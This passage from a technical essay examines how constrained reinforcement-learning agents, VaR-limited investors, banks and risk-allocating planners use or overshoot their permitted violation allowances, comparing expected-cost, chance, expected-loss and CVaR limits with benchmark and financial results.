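The same search is much harder in the cave task. The agent's cost was 408.35 with a penalty of 0.1 and 399.14 with a penalty of 0.5, but it dropped to 2.29 with a penalty of 1. Somewhere between 0.5 and 1, the agent switches from jumping to climbing down, so a small change in the penalty can cause a large change in cost, as in the earlier driving example.

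Reaching the limit isn't evidence that an agent uses its allowance well. In the cave task, PPOLag used most of its budget, with a cost of 44.96, while an agent with a fixed penalty had a cost of only 0.69 and earned 61 per cent more reward. When Tomilin and colleagues also gave PPOLag a larger and more confusing set of controls, it still kept to its budgets, but its reward in the lava task fell by more than a third. As long as an agent has slack, the program keeps lowering the penalty for violations, whether or not the agent has learned to gain anything from them. An unskilled agent can therefore use up its allowance on violations that don't increase its reward.

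### Agents that stop short of the limit

Fan and colleagues compared their boundary-seeking method with two others, CRPO and ESPO, on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. CRPO takes steps that improve reward when the policy meets the limit and steps that reduce cost when it doesn't. ESPO combines the two kinds of step according to how much they conflict. Both settled well inside the limit, while the boundary-seeking method stayed close to it and earned the highest reward.

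The higher reward suggests that the other two agents could have gained by using the rest of their allowance, in which case stopping short was a failure to optimize. But the methods differ in other ways too, so the unused allowance may not explain the whole gap in reward, and the comparison covered only this task. Ji and colleagues tested eight methods on the same task and found costs between 0.73 and 1.50 times the limit, so the task's hazards don't force agents to stay below it. A higher cost didn't reliably bring a higher reward. PPOLag had the highest cost but earned only 47 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward, while TRPO-Lag, another Lagrangian method, earned 72 per cent with a cost of 0.91 times the limit.

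Slack can also mean that an agent has barely learned its task. When Ji and colleagues trained the four-legged robot to reach goals, three methods had costs that rounded to 0.00, but their rewards were only 0 to 5 per cent of PPO's. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which limits the estimated cost of each policy update, earned 30 per cent of PPO's reward while using half the allowance, so a much better policy was available within the limit. A robot that can hardly walk rarely reaches a hazard, so its low cost is little evidence of caution.

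In other tasks, the unused allowance may be worth very little. In the six velocity tasks, 21 of the 48 results for the constrained methods used less than half the limit. With the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, the best method earned 48 per cent of PPO's reward at a cost of 0.04, while a method that used its whole allowance earned 43 per cent. Speeding for a small part of an episode probably adds little distance, so an agent that leaves such an allowance unused may be close to optimal.

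### Agents that overshoot

In the navigation tasks, the constrained methods exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 results, the worst by a factor of 5.5. In the velocity tasks, they exceeded it in only four of 48. Ji and colleagues link the difference to randomness, since the navigation tasks vary much more from one episode to the next.

An agent that exceeds its limit might be trading safety for reward, or it might be bad at the task. In the task where a racing car presses buttons, all eight constrained methods exceeded the limit, with costs between 1.19 and 5.23. None earned more than 2 per cent of PPO's reward, and most earned zero or negative reward. In another task, an agent that ignored cost had a cost of 2.38. A car trained with a PID method had a slightly higher cost, 2.47, and earned 3 per cent as much reward. These agents gained almost nothing from their violations, so it would be a mistake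 to describe them as exploiting a loophole.

The task in which a car drives round a circle looks more like a trade of violations for reward. Three methods with costs of about three times the limit earned around 1.7 times PPO's reward, while the two methods closest to the limit earned only about 0.8 times PPO's reward. But the three agents were exceeding the limit, so their behaviour shows that training penalised cost too lightly, not that they had learned to use the violations the limit allowed.

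Results also depend on which implementation of an algorithm the experimenter runs. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO-Lag with the same limit of 25. On a task with a running humanoid, the average costs were 2.38, 0.79 and 0.01 times the limit. The first two earned nearly the same reward, 72 and 71 per cent of PPO's, so the first incurred three times the cost for almost no extra reward. Because implementations of one algorithm can differ this much, a single result can't establish how that algorithm uses an allowance.

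### Violations with a limit of zero

An agent with a limit of zero has no allowance to use, so its violations must have another cause. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested PPOLag and CPO with a limit of zero in eight Safety Gym environments. Both kept violating it. At the end of training, PPOLag's average cost was 0.105 to 1.587 times that of unconstrained PPO, and CPO's was 0.231 to 1.052 times. Both had a higher average cost than PPO when there was a single very small hazard. These ratios don't show how large the costs were, so a high ratio may compare two small numbers.

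Agents could avoid all violations in these environments. Zhao and colleagues also tested a safeguard that uses a simulator to check where each action would lead and replaces unsafe actions. It had no violations in any of the eight environments and earned between 73 and 108 per cent of PPO's reward. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of PPOLag and CPO to trial and error, since an agent that learns this way has to enter hazards to find out how heavily they are penalized. The safeguard avoids this, but it requires a model that can predict the next state.

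Tomilin and colleagues found smaller violations in the zero-budget runs described earlier. PPOLag's cost was above zero in five of the six tasks. In the lava task it was 12.49, compared with 1,410 for PPO, and in the other four it was between 0.13 and 0.65.

In Lagrangian training with a limit of zero, the cost in a round can never be below the limit, so under the simple update above the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Violations that persist despite this are failures of learning or exploration. The same failures presumably occur with a limit of 25. If an agent trained with that limit has an average cost of 20, some of that cost may come from using the allowance and some from error, and only a comparison with a lower limit can indicate how much comes from each.

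### When caution in one round cancels violations in another

The cost in the six-round example averaged 25 because three very cautious rounds made up for two unsafe ones. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, measured the share of policies produced during training that exceeded the limit in 12 Safety Gym tasks. For PPOLag, the share was between 34 and 90 per cent, and between 39 and 61 per cent in ten of the tasks. We would expect a share near half if the cost swung evenly around the limit, although the share doesn't show how large the swings were.

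Sikchi and colleagues' own method applies a penalty that grows without bound as a policy update approaches the estimated edge of the safe region. In 11 of the 12 tasks, at most 4 per cent of its policies exceeded the limit. The method sometimes reduced the reward. In one goal task, its final policy earned 48 per cent of PPO's reward, compared with 83 per cent for PPOLag.

Whether such swings count as violations depends on how one adds them up. Research on online learning, which scores an agent on every round while it learns, uses two totals:

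$$V_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad V_K^{+}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\}$$

The signed total *V* subtracts slack in one round from excess in another, while the positive-part total *V*⁺ counts only the excess. In the six-round example, *V* is 0 and *V*⁺ is 55. The price update depends on *V*, so keeping the price bounded does not by itself bound *V*⁺.

The signed total suits harms such as energy use, which later savings can offset, but not collisions. If all the training happens in a simulator, neither total measures real harm, and the policy that matters is the one the designer deploys.

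*V*⁺ is harder to control, but some recent algorithms have proven bounds on it. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that its algorithm keeps *V*⁺ to the order of √T over T episodes when the costs come from a fixed random process. Under this measure, an agent can't make up for large early violations by playing safe later. The proof doesn't require Slater's condition, the common assumption that some policy keeps costs strictly below the limit. Some earlier bounds grew weaker as that margin shrank.

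In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), both *V*⁺ and the reward lost relative to the best policy also grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, with high probability. The proof splits *V*⁺ into the amount by which the true cost exceeds the algorithm's estimate and the amount by which that estimate exceeds the limit. Neither part can be negative, so slack in one episode can't offset excess in another.

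Suppose a learner alternates forever between average costs of 35 and 15, with a limit of 25. Its signed total never exceeds 10, but its positive-part total, *V*⁺, grows by 10 every two rounds, reaching 50,000 after 10,000 rounds and 5 million after a million. A square-root bound on *V*⁺ rules out this pattern, because the bound grows only about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The average excess per round must therefore shrink towards zero.

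*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) covers the harder case in which the constraints may change adversarially during learning. All this theory relies on assumptions about the problem, such as costs and dynamics that are linear in known features, so its guarantees don't automatically apply to neural networks trained with PPOLag.

A bound on *V*⁺ also doesn't stop a policy from using its full allowance. A policy with an average cost of exactly 25 in every round has a *V*⁺ of zero, and within each round, safe episodes can still offset dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of 100 test episodes were unsafe even for policies whose median cost met the limit.

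### What an experiment would have to record

An agent with an average cost of 24 and a limit of 25 may have followed the limit, or it may have ended up there by chance. Telling these apart requires training agents on the same task with several limits and changing nothing else. If training responds to the allowance, the average cost should rise with the limit until more allowance stops being useful, whereas the cost of an agent that is failing to learn should stay roughly the same at every limit.

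The range should include a limit of zero, to measure how many violations occur with no allowance, and one above the cost of an unconstrained agent, to check that the cost stops rising. Several runs per limit would show how much of the variation is due to chance. The experimenter should also report reward at each limit, because an agent whose cost rises without a gain in reward is wasting its allowance. Fan and colleagues report the distance between an agent's cost and its limit, which they believe earlier work had not done explicitly. This is useful, but an absolute distance doesn't show whether the cost is above or below the limit.

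Even a good sweep of limits may show only that the training program responds to them, because a PPOLag policy can use its whole allowance without representing the limit. To test whether the agent itself responds, the experimenter has to include the remaining budget in the agent's observations and vary it while keeping the trained policy fixed.

The experimenter also has to record when each violation happens. Tomilin and colleagues point out that policies that behave very differently can have the same reward and cost. Their maps show where an agent went but not when it used its budget. Suppose an agent that can see its remaining budget drives round hazards for most of an episode, then cuts through them near the end whenever it has budget left. If it stops cutting through them when the experimenter removes the leftover budget but keeps the hazards and goals the same, it is responding to the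 allowance. With a log of each violation's time, place and surroundings, the experimenter could spot this pattern and check whether a moving obstacle had forced the robot into the hazard.

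## What does a limit on the probability of violation leave free?

When a violation means that a loss *X* exceeds a level *L*, a chance constraint caps its probability at δ:

$$\Pr(X>L)\le\delta$$

Financial firms usually write this rule as a cap on Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given probability over a given period. If a bank's 5 per cent VaR for tomorrow is £10 million, it has a 5 per cent chance of losing more than that. Capping that VaR at £10 million means keeping the chance of a larger loss at or below 5 per cent, which is a chance constraint with δ = 0.05.

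The constraint does not limit how severe a violation may be. Suppose two plans each break a limit in 5 per cent of episodes, but the cautious plan exceeds it by 1 unit and the reckless plan by 100. Both satisfy the constraint, although the average excess per episode is 0.05 for the cautious plan and 5 for the reckless one. If the cautious plan earns a reward of 10 and the reckless plan earns 10.01, an optimizer picks the reckless plan, because neither the reward nor the constraint accounts for the hundredfold difference in severity.

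A limit on the probability of violation also doesn't restrict further violations in the same episode. A car that has left its lane once on a trip can leave it ten more times without using more of the allowance.

The probability of violation is an expected cost, where the cost is 1 for an episode that contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the mixing argument for expected costs applies here too. When the limit binds and the policy may randomize between whole episodes, an optimal policy violates with probability exactly δ.

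### An investor with a floor

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out which violations an optimizer chooses under such a limit. They model a risk-averse investor, who values each extra pound less than the one before. The investor maximizes the expected utility of their wealth on a final date, but must keep that wealth at or above a floor *F* with probability at least 1 − δ.

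In the model, the investor can buy a claim for each state the economy might end up in, which pays out only in that state. Choosing an investment strategy therefore means choosing how much wealth to have in each state, given what the claims cost. The state price ξ is the cost today of one pound in a given state, divided by that state's probability. It is high when the economy does badly, because money is scarce then. A pound in a state with a probability of 1 per cent costs 3 pence if ξ is 3, and half a penny if ξ is 0.5.

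Without a limit, the investor buys less wealth in states where it is more expensive. With the limit, the best final wealth is

$$W=\begin{cases}I(y\xi) & \text{if }\xi<\xi_{\text{low}}\\[2pt] F & \text{if }\xi_{\text{low}}\le\xi<\xi_{\text{high}}\\[2pt] I(y\xi) & \text{if }\xi\ge\xi_{\text{high}}\end{cases}$$

*I* is the inverse of marginal utility, which converts a price into the amount of wealth worth buying at that price, and *y* is a multiplier that makes the investor's spending equal their starting wealth. The upper threshold is set so that the states beyond it have a total probability of δ.

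In one of Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, the investor has logarithmic utility, a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9 and a horizon of one year, and δ is 1 per cent. The formulas then give these results:

| States | State price | Probability | Final wealth without a limit | Final wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Below 0.99 | 62% | Above 1.01 | Above 0.90 |
| Intermediate | 0.99 to 2.23 | 37% | 1.01 down to 0.45 | 0.90 |
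| Worst | Above 2.23 | 1% | Below 0.45 | Below 0.40 |

The investor insures the intermediate states in full and leaves the worst ones uninsured. If two equally likely states have state prices of 1.2 and 3, raising wealth to the floor costs nearly ten times as much in the second, because each pound is more expensive there and wealth starts further below the floor. The extra wealth is also more useful in the second state, but Basak and Shapiro prove that the cost of insurance outgrows its benefit as the state price rises. The investor therefore saves most by falling below the floor in the most expensive states. Every risk-averse investor in the model leaves the same states uninsured, whatever their preferences or starting wealth.

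The investor pays for insuring the intermediate states by ending up with less in all the others. In the example, wealth in both the good and the worst states is about 11 per cent lower than without a limit. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the constrained investor keeps 0.35 on average, compared with 0.40 for an unconstrained investor.

This is a real defect in the rule, but a small one. In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst states were 1 to 10 per cent larger than an unconstrained investor's. In the example, the limit reduces the chance of finishing below the floor from about 28 per cent to 1 per cent. It also reduces the average shortfall across all outcomes by about nine-tenths, from about 0.051 to 0.005.

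Whether this behaviour is exploitation depends on the limit's purpose. If the purpose was to make losses rare, the investor has served it. Basak and Shapiro assume that regulators want to prevent losses large enough to drive firms out of business. By that standard, the investor has complied with the limit but defeated its purpose.

### Gambling near the threshold

The investor's planned wealth drops from 0.90 to 0.40 when the state price rises above 2.23. If the state price is close to that threshold shortly before the final date, a small market move determines which of the two amounts the investor needs. To be able to reach either amount, the investor holds more shares than an unconstrained investor would, so a rise in the market brings their wealth back to the floor of 0.90 and a fall leaves it far below.

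Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002) call this a gambling strategy in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices and the volatility smile*. They modelled a market in which half the investors had a VaR limit, and found that the limits usually made share prices less volatile. But when δ was 5 per cent, annual returns worse than −25 per cent were more likely than in a market without limits. A very high floor also made extreme falls more likely.

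When only the probability of violation is limited, an optimizer can turn a safety improvement into larger violations, even if it isn't gambling. Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan (2025), in *Risk-taking in financial networks*, modelled firms that own shares in one another and that each keep their probability of default at a fixed level. Cross-ownership partly insures a firm against large losses, because it can draw on the value of its shares in the others. That would lower its probability of default, but the firm responds by investing more in risky assets until the probability is back at its target. Creditors then lose more when a default happens. This holds for every firm if a shock stays with the firm it hits, and on average if the shock strains the whole system.

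### Limiting the expected loss instead

Basak and Shapiro propose a limit on the expected size of the loss, weighted by state prices:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,\max(F-W,\,0)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Every pound below the floor now uses up some of the allowance ε, so the investor gains by keeping shortfalls small. They still insure the intermediate states in full, and they also partly insure the worst ones, where they end up with more than an unconstrained investor would. Planned wealth no longer jumps at a threshold, which removes the reason to gamble, so the investor never holds a larger share of their wealth in risky assets than they would without a limit.

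In the states that a VaR-limited investor leaves uninsured, losses under a VaR limit were between about 1 and 16 times those under the expected-loss limit, and often between 2 and 10 times. These ratios compare two rules and don't measure the harm done by VaR limits. Comparing a VaR limit with no rule gives a much smaller figure, 1 to 10 per cent. The ratios also depend heavily on how strict the expected-loss limit is. For a logarithmic investor with a one-year horizon and δ at 5 per cent, the ratio falls from 9.9 to 2.6 when ε is loosened from 0.5 to 2 per cent of starting wealth.

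A limit on expected loss still has the weakness of any limit on an average, because it can allow a rare, very large loss in place of frequent small ones. A limit on Conditional Value at Risk also accounts for severity.

### Does it help to check more often?

Basak and Shapiro's limit applies to wealth on one date, and the investor can trade freely until then. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) object that firms in practice re-evaluate VaR continually. In their model, a trader whose limit is re-evaluated this way always takes less risk than an unconstrained trader and is less likely to suffer an extreme loss. They also show that any limit on the average loss in the tail has an equivalent VaR limit, and vice versa.

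Basak and Shapiro, however, report that their solution keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly over time. The difference probably comes from what the trader can do between checks. A limit on wealth at a series of dates leaves the trader free to choose which states to insure before each date, while a limit that applies at every moment mainly restricts the size of the current position, and therefore how much the trader can gamble. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* covers an intermediate case, with limits imposed at the start and again at one later date. The extra check reduced extreme risks under both VaR and expected-loss limits, and the expected-loss version worked better.

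Frequent checks don't help against a loss that is unlikely on any single day. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash that has a 0.5 per cent chance each day. The crash is too rare to affect a 1 per cent daily VaR, so the trader can sell any amount of insurance and still pass every check. Over a year of 250 trading days, the chance of at least one crash is about 71 per cent.

Sudden price changes also affect the original result. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) adds price jumps to Basak and Shapiro's model and lets the investor use options to guard against them. When the market charges for protection as if jumps were 1.5 times as frequent as they are, the threshold for leaving a state uninsured rises from 2.23 to 3.51. An investor who overlooked jumps and kept the old threshold would fall below the floor more often than the limit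 allows, because of a modelling error rather than a clever use of the rule.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that jumps also reduce the problem of larger losses, because the constrained investor is better off than an unconstrained one in more of the bad states before the final date. Their figures for the final date suggest the opposite. In the uninsured states, the constrained investor's wealth is about 18 per cent below the unconstrained investor's, compared with 11 per cent when protection against jumps carries no extra charge. The gap is 25 per cent when protection is priced as if jumps were twice as frequent as they are. Jumps therefore seem to leave the constrained investor worse off in fewer bad states, but with larger losses in the very worst ones.

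### What banks do with their permitted exceptions

Banking regulation contains an explicit allowance of this kind. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the international Basel rules, under which a bank estimates the VaR of its trading portfolio with its own model. The bank's capital requirement for market risk is at least three times its ten-day 1 per cent VaR. Regulators test the model by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank loses more than its reported daily VaR.

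An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises with each exception. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4. The margin between 2.5 and four makes it less likely that a bank with an accurate model is penalised for bad luck, though such a model would still produce five or more exceptions in about 11 per cent of years.

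The test counts exceptions but does not measure their size. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR breaches* (2025), Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan each had two exceptions in the second quarter of 2025. Goldman Sachs lost $295 million on its two days and JP Morgan lost $188 million, but the Federal Reserve raised only JP Morgan's multiplier, to 3.5, because JP Morgan had also had exceptions in earlier quarters. This illustrates the gap in the rule, but it isn't evidence that either bank took advantage of it, since markets were unusually turbulent that quarter after the United States announced new tariffs.

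Begley and colleagues collected more systematic evidence from 497 quarterly reports by large American, Canadian and European banks, covering 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the rate varied widely over time, so the average is not evidence that the banks stayed close to the limit. In calm periods they used a small part of the allowance, averaging 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. During the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009, they averaged 1.52, far more than expected.

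A crisis can make any model fail, so Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had the exceptions. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after adjusting for lasting differences between banks and conditions that affected all of them. A bank short of capital has the most to gain from reporting a low VaR, because doing so immediately reduces the capital it must hold, while any penalty comes later.

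The boundary between the green and yellow zones provides a further test. A bank just inside the green zone has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank that has just entered the yellow zone has less to lose because it already faces much of the extra regulatory scrutiny. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at the boundary. Their case for deliberate under-reporting is good, but it is still an inference from patterns across banks.

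Basak and Shapiro's investor measures risk correctly and falls below the floor with exactly the permitted probability, but suffers large losses when that happens. A bank that under-reports its VaR instead breaks the limit and hides it, because its true probability of exceeding the stated VaR is higher than 1 per cent. Counts of exceptions can reveal under-reporting but not the investor's behaviour, which would produce the expected number of exceptions. Detecting that behaviour would require data on the size of losses beyond VaR and an estimate of what the bank would have lost without the rule.

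The rules let banks choose their simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data they use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that these choices lead to systematic differences in reported risk and that banks with little equity tend to choose less conservative methods. A bank that picks a lenient method because it is short of capital may comply with every written requirement and still defeat the purpose of measuring its risk.

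### A limit for each step or for the whole trajectory

A robot or a spacecraft can violate a constraint at many moments, so a designer has to decide what the probability refers to. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of violation at each step. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation over the whole trajectory. If violations at different steps are independent, a 1 per cent limit at each of 100 steps allows about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, consider joint limits the more natural choice for most applications.

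A joint limit is hard to calculate directly, so planners often split it into individual limits. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step. A planner therefore meets a joint limit Δ if it assigns each step *i* a risk δᵢ such that

$$\sum_i \delta_i\le\Delta$$

A planner with a limit on the probability of violation doesn't have to assign the same risk to every step. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the example of a racing car that may have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall. A good driver passes close to the wall at a corner because this shortens the route, but stays well away from it on the straight, where going closer would gain nothing.

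In a similar case, suppose the total limit is 1 per cent and the car's sideways position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a metre. Each metre of safety margin adds 2 seconds at the corner but only 0.1 seconds on the straight.

| Split of the risk | Risk at corner | Risk on straight | Margin at corner | Margin on straight | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.29 m | 1.29 m | 2.70 s |
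| Fastest | 0.96% | 0.04% | 1.17 m | 1.69 m | 2.51 s |

Under the equal split, accepting another 0.01 percentage points of risk saves about 0.007 seconds at the corner and a twentieth of that on the straight. The planner therefore saves time by moving risk from the straight to the corner until another 0.01 points would save about 0.004 seconds in either place. This shared rate of time saved per unit of risk works like the Lagrange multiplier on an expected-cost budget. Basak and Shapiro's investor follows the same logic in using the permitted 1 per cent on the states that are most expensive to insure.

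Pilipovsky and Tsiotras automate the search with an algorithm that starts by splitting the permitted risk equally among the steps and finding the best controller for that split. Where a step's true risk is lower than its assigned share, the algorithm takes back part of the difference and divides it among the steps that use their full share. It repeats this until the plan stops improving. They tested it on a spacecraft that had to approach another while staying within its line of sight, with a permitted failure probability of 3 per cent. The optimized split brought the true probability very close to 3 per cent, whereas the equal split left part of the allowance unused.

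Splitting a joint limit can waste some of the allowance, because the sum of the probabilities at each step counts an outcome twice if it involves violations at two steps. Ono and colleagues show that the waste is usually small. If violations at different steps are independent, a limit of 1 per cent leads to a true failure probability of about 0.99 per cent. The waste is large only when violations tend to occur together. In the extreme case, if a violation at one of *N* steps always means a violation at all of them, a limit of Δ leads to a true probability of only Δ/*N*.

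In all these examples, the designers deliberately built their planners to move risk to where it brings the most reward. This becomes a problem when some violations do more harm than others. If spectators stand at the corner and the straight runs past an empty field, the fastest plan puts 96 per cent of the risk next to the spectators. A joint limit counts a crash in either place as one failure, and the planner has no other information about which is worse.

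A designer can prevent some of this by setting separate limits for different kinds of failure, which the planner of Ono and colleagues allows. In one of their scenarios, a small passenger aircraft has to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, by way of a scenic area. Its chance of failing to complete the trip as planned must stay below 1 per cent, and its chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must stay below 0.0001 per cent. The planner can't use the larger allowance to fly closer to the storm, but within the smaller one it will still take risks wherever they save the most.

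## Does a limit on the average of the worst cases stop this?

A limit on Conditional Value at Risk makes severity count. With α = 0.1 it caps the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, so an episode in that group uses up more of the allowance the worse it is. In finance the same quantity often goes by the name of expected shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that makes it practical to optimize:

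$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here *C* is the cost of an episode and ν is a threshold. The formula is the minimum, over all choices of ν, of ν plus the average excess of *C* over ν divided by α. Raising ν by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts Pr(*C* > ν)/α from the second. These changes balance when a share α of episodes lies above the threshold, so the minimizing ν is the Value at Risk.

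Suppose that out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 10, five have a cost of 40 and five have a cost of 80. With a threshold of 10, the average excess over the threshold is 5, and 10 + 5/0.1 = 60, which is the average cost of the ten worst episodes. Thresholds of 0 and 50 give 150 and 65, so neither gives the minimum.

A chance constraint treats the cautious and reckless plans from the previous section the same, although the cautious plan exceeds the limit by 1 unit and the reckless plan by 100. With α = 0.05, their CVaRs (the averages over the worst 5% of cases) differ by 99 units.

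A CVaR limit also imposes a chance constraint, because CVaR is never lower than VaR. If the worst 10 per cent of episodes average at most 25, then fewer than 10 per cent of episodes can exceed 25. CVaR is also easier to minimize. Given a sample of scenarios, finding the portfolio with the lowest CVaR can reduce to a linear program, whereas VaR can have many local minima.

### What the limit still permits

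If the CVaR limit is 25 and covers the worst 10 per cent of episodes, one episode in a hundred may have a cost of 250 when the others have none. One in a thousand may have a cost of 2,500 on the same condition. A limit of 25 on the average over all episodes would permit ten times as much in each case, so the CVaR limit makes the largest permitted disaster ten times smaller but still allows it. The maximum is lower when other bad episodes also have costs. For example, if ninety-nine episodes in a hundred have a cost of 20 each, the worst may have a cost of only 70.

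A CVaR limit allows more violations when they are spread evenly across trips. Of the three cars that earlier cut a quarter of all corners on average, only the one that cuts exactly 25 corners on every trip meets a CVaR limit of 25, and it loses no reward. This works well if the limit is meant to control tyre wear, but not if the designer meant the allowance for emergencies, because the car uses it up on every trip.

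An optimizer still has reason to use the whole allowance, because the earlier mixing argument also applies to CVaR. With ν fixed at the policy's Value at Risk, the expression inside the braces rises in proportion to the share of riskier episodes, and CVaR can't exceed that expression.

In finance, averaging within the tail can hide losses of any size. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and buyers pay a penny for each pound of insurance against it, 200 times the expected payout. A trader who sells £100 million of cover collects £1 million and loses a net £99 million if the disaster happens. But the disaster makes up only 1/200 of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, and the trader gains £1 million in the rest, so the average over that 1 per cent is a gain of about £0.5 million. Selling ten times as much cover multiplies that gain by ten, so a CVaR limit never stops the trader.

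Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, prove that a CVaR limit fails to restrain a trader with limited liability exactly when the market offers trades of this kind. Such a trader shares in the gains but can lose no more than a job and a reputation. Doubling a position doubles its CVaR, so a trade whose CVaR is zero or negative stays within the limit at any size. These trades always exist in the Black–Scholes model of option prices when risky assets earn a premium. With normally distributed assets and a 1 per cent tail, they would need an unrealistically high return for the risk. For options on the S&P 500 share index, whether they existed depended on the probability model, and some plausible models allowed them even for very small tails.

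Armstrong and Brigo also prove that a limit does restrain these traders if it is based on a penalty that grows faster than the loss. Checking a CVaR limit frequently helps less reliably. According to *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020), a strict enough CVaR limit that applies throughout the trading period restrains a trader who can hold only the underlying assets. But a trader with access to derivatives can keep renewing bets like the insurance sale and pass every check. Unbounded losses are mainly a financial problem, because a robot's episode has a fixed length, which usually caps the damage from any one run.

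### The worst episodes in robot navigation

Benchmark results usually give only the average cost per episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also measured the costliest episodes. They trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five standard methods that limit average cost, using the usual limit of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes in new layouts and averaged the ten highest episode costs.

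In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons. SAC-Lag and FOCOPS are two more constrained training methods. Most rows show the average of three training runs.

| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Cost of worst 10% | Multiple of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
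| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In eight of the nine results, the agents also broke the limit on average cost, so high costs in the worst cases are to be expected. Ji and colleagues found average costs much closer to the limit on a similar task, while four of the five methods here averaged about twice the limit on PointGoal1. The agents here trained for a million steps and may have needed more.

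CPO is the exception, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-decile cost of 139. The worst tenth of its episodes account for 13.9 of those 19 units, and the other nine-tenths average less than 6. But CPO's return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other methods. In a later test with a box-pushing task, SAC-Lag had a mean cost of 8, a worst-decile cost of 76, and a return of about zero. These cases show that an agent can have a compliant average and a very bad tail, but neither agent could do its task, so they don't show that this happens with a skilled agent.

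### Four stronger constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. Thirteen runs used feasibility gating, in which the program learns to predict violations and uses the prediction to penalize unsafe actions or to stop pursuing reward temporarily. Four runs showed the agent how much of its violation limit was left and replaced its reward with a penalty once it exceeded the limit. In twelve runs, the multiplier responded to the worst recent training episodes instead of the average across all recent episodes. The last nine used a quantile critic, a network that predicts the distribution of future violations for each state and action, and penalized the upper part of that distribution.

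All four families failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the worst-decile cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two families also tested on PointButton1 had worst-decile costs of 200 to 420 and almost no return.

The agents may have remained so unsafe after giving up nearly all their reward because they stopped pursuing their goals without learning to stay out of hazards. In that case, a larger penalty eliminates the reward they earn but not the violations. In the navigation episodes with the most violations by another agent the researchers trained, violations built up over much of the episode. That looks more like a robot lingering in hazards or repeatedly entering them than one taking a few shortcuts to earn more reward.

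### Why running was easier

The results were much better in four tasks where a simulated runner incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours promising, uncertain actions. It kept the worst-decile cost within 25 in every training run for three of the runners. For the fourth, it did so in four of five runs, and the cost reached 28.3 in the other. On the half-cheetah, its worst-decile cost was 0, compared with 597 for SAC-Lag.

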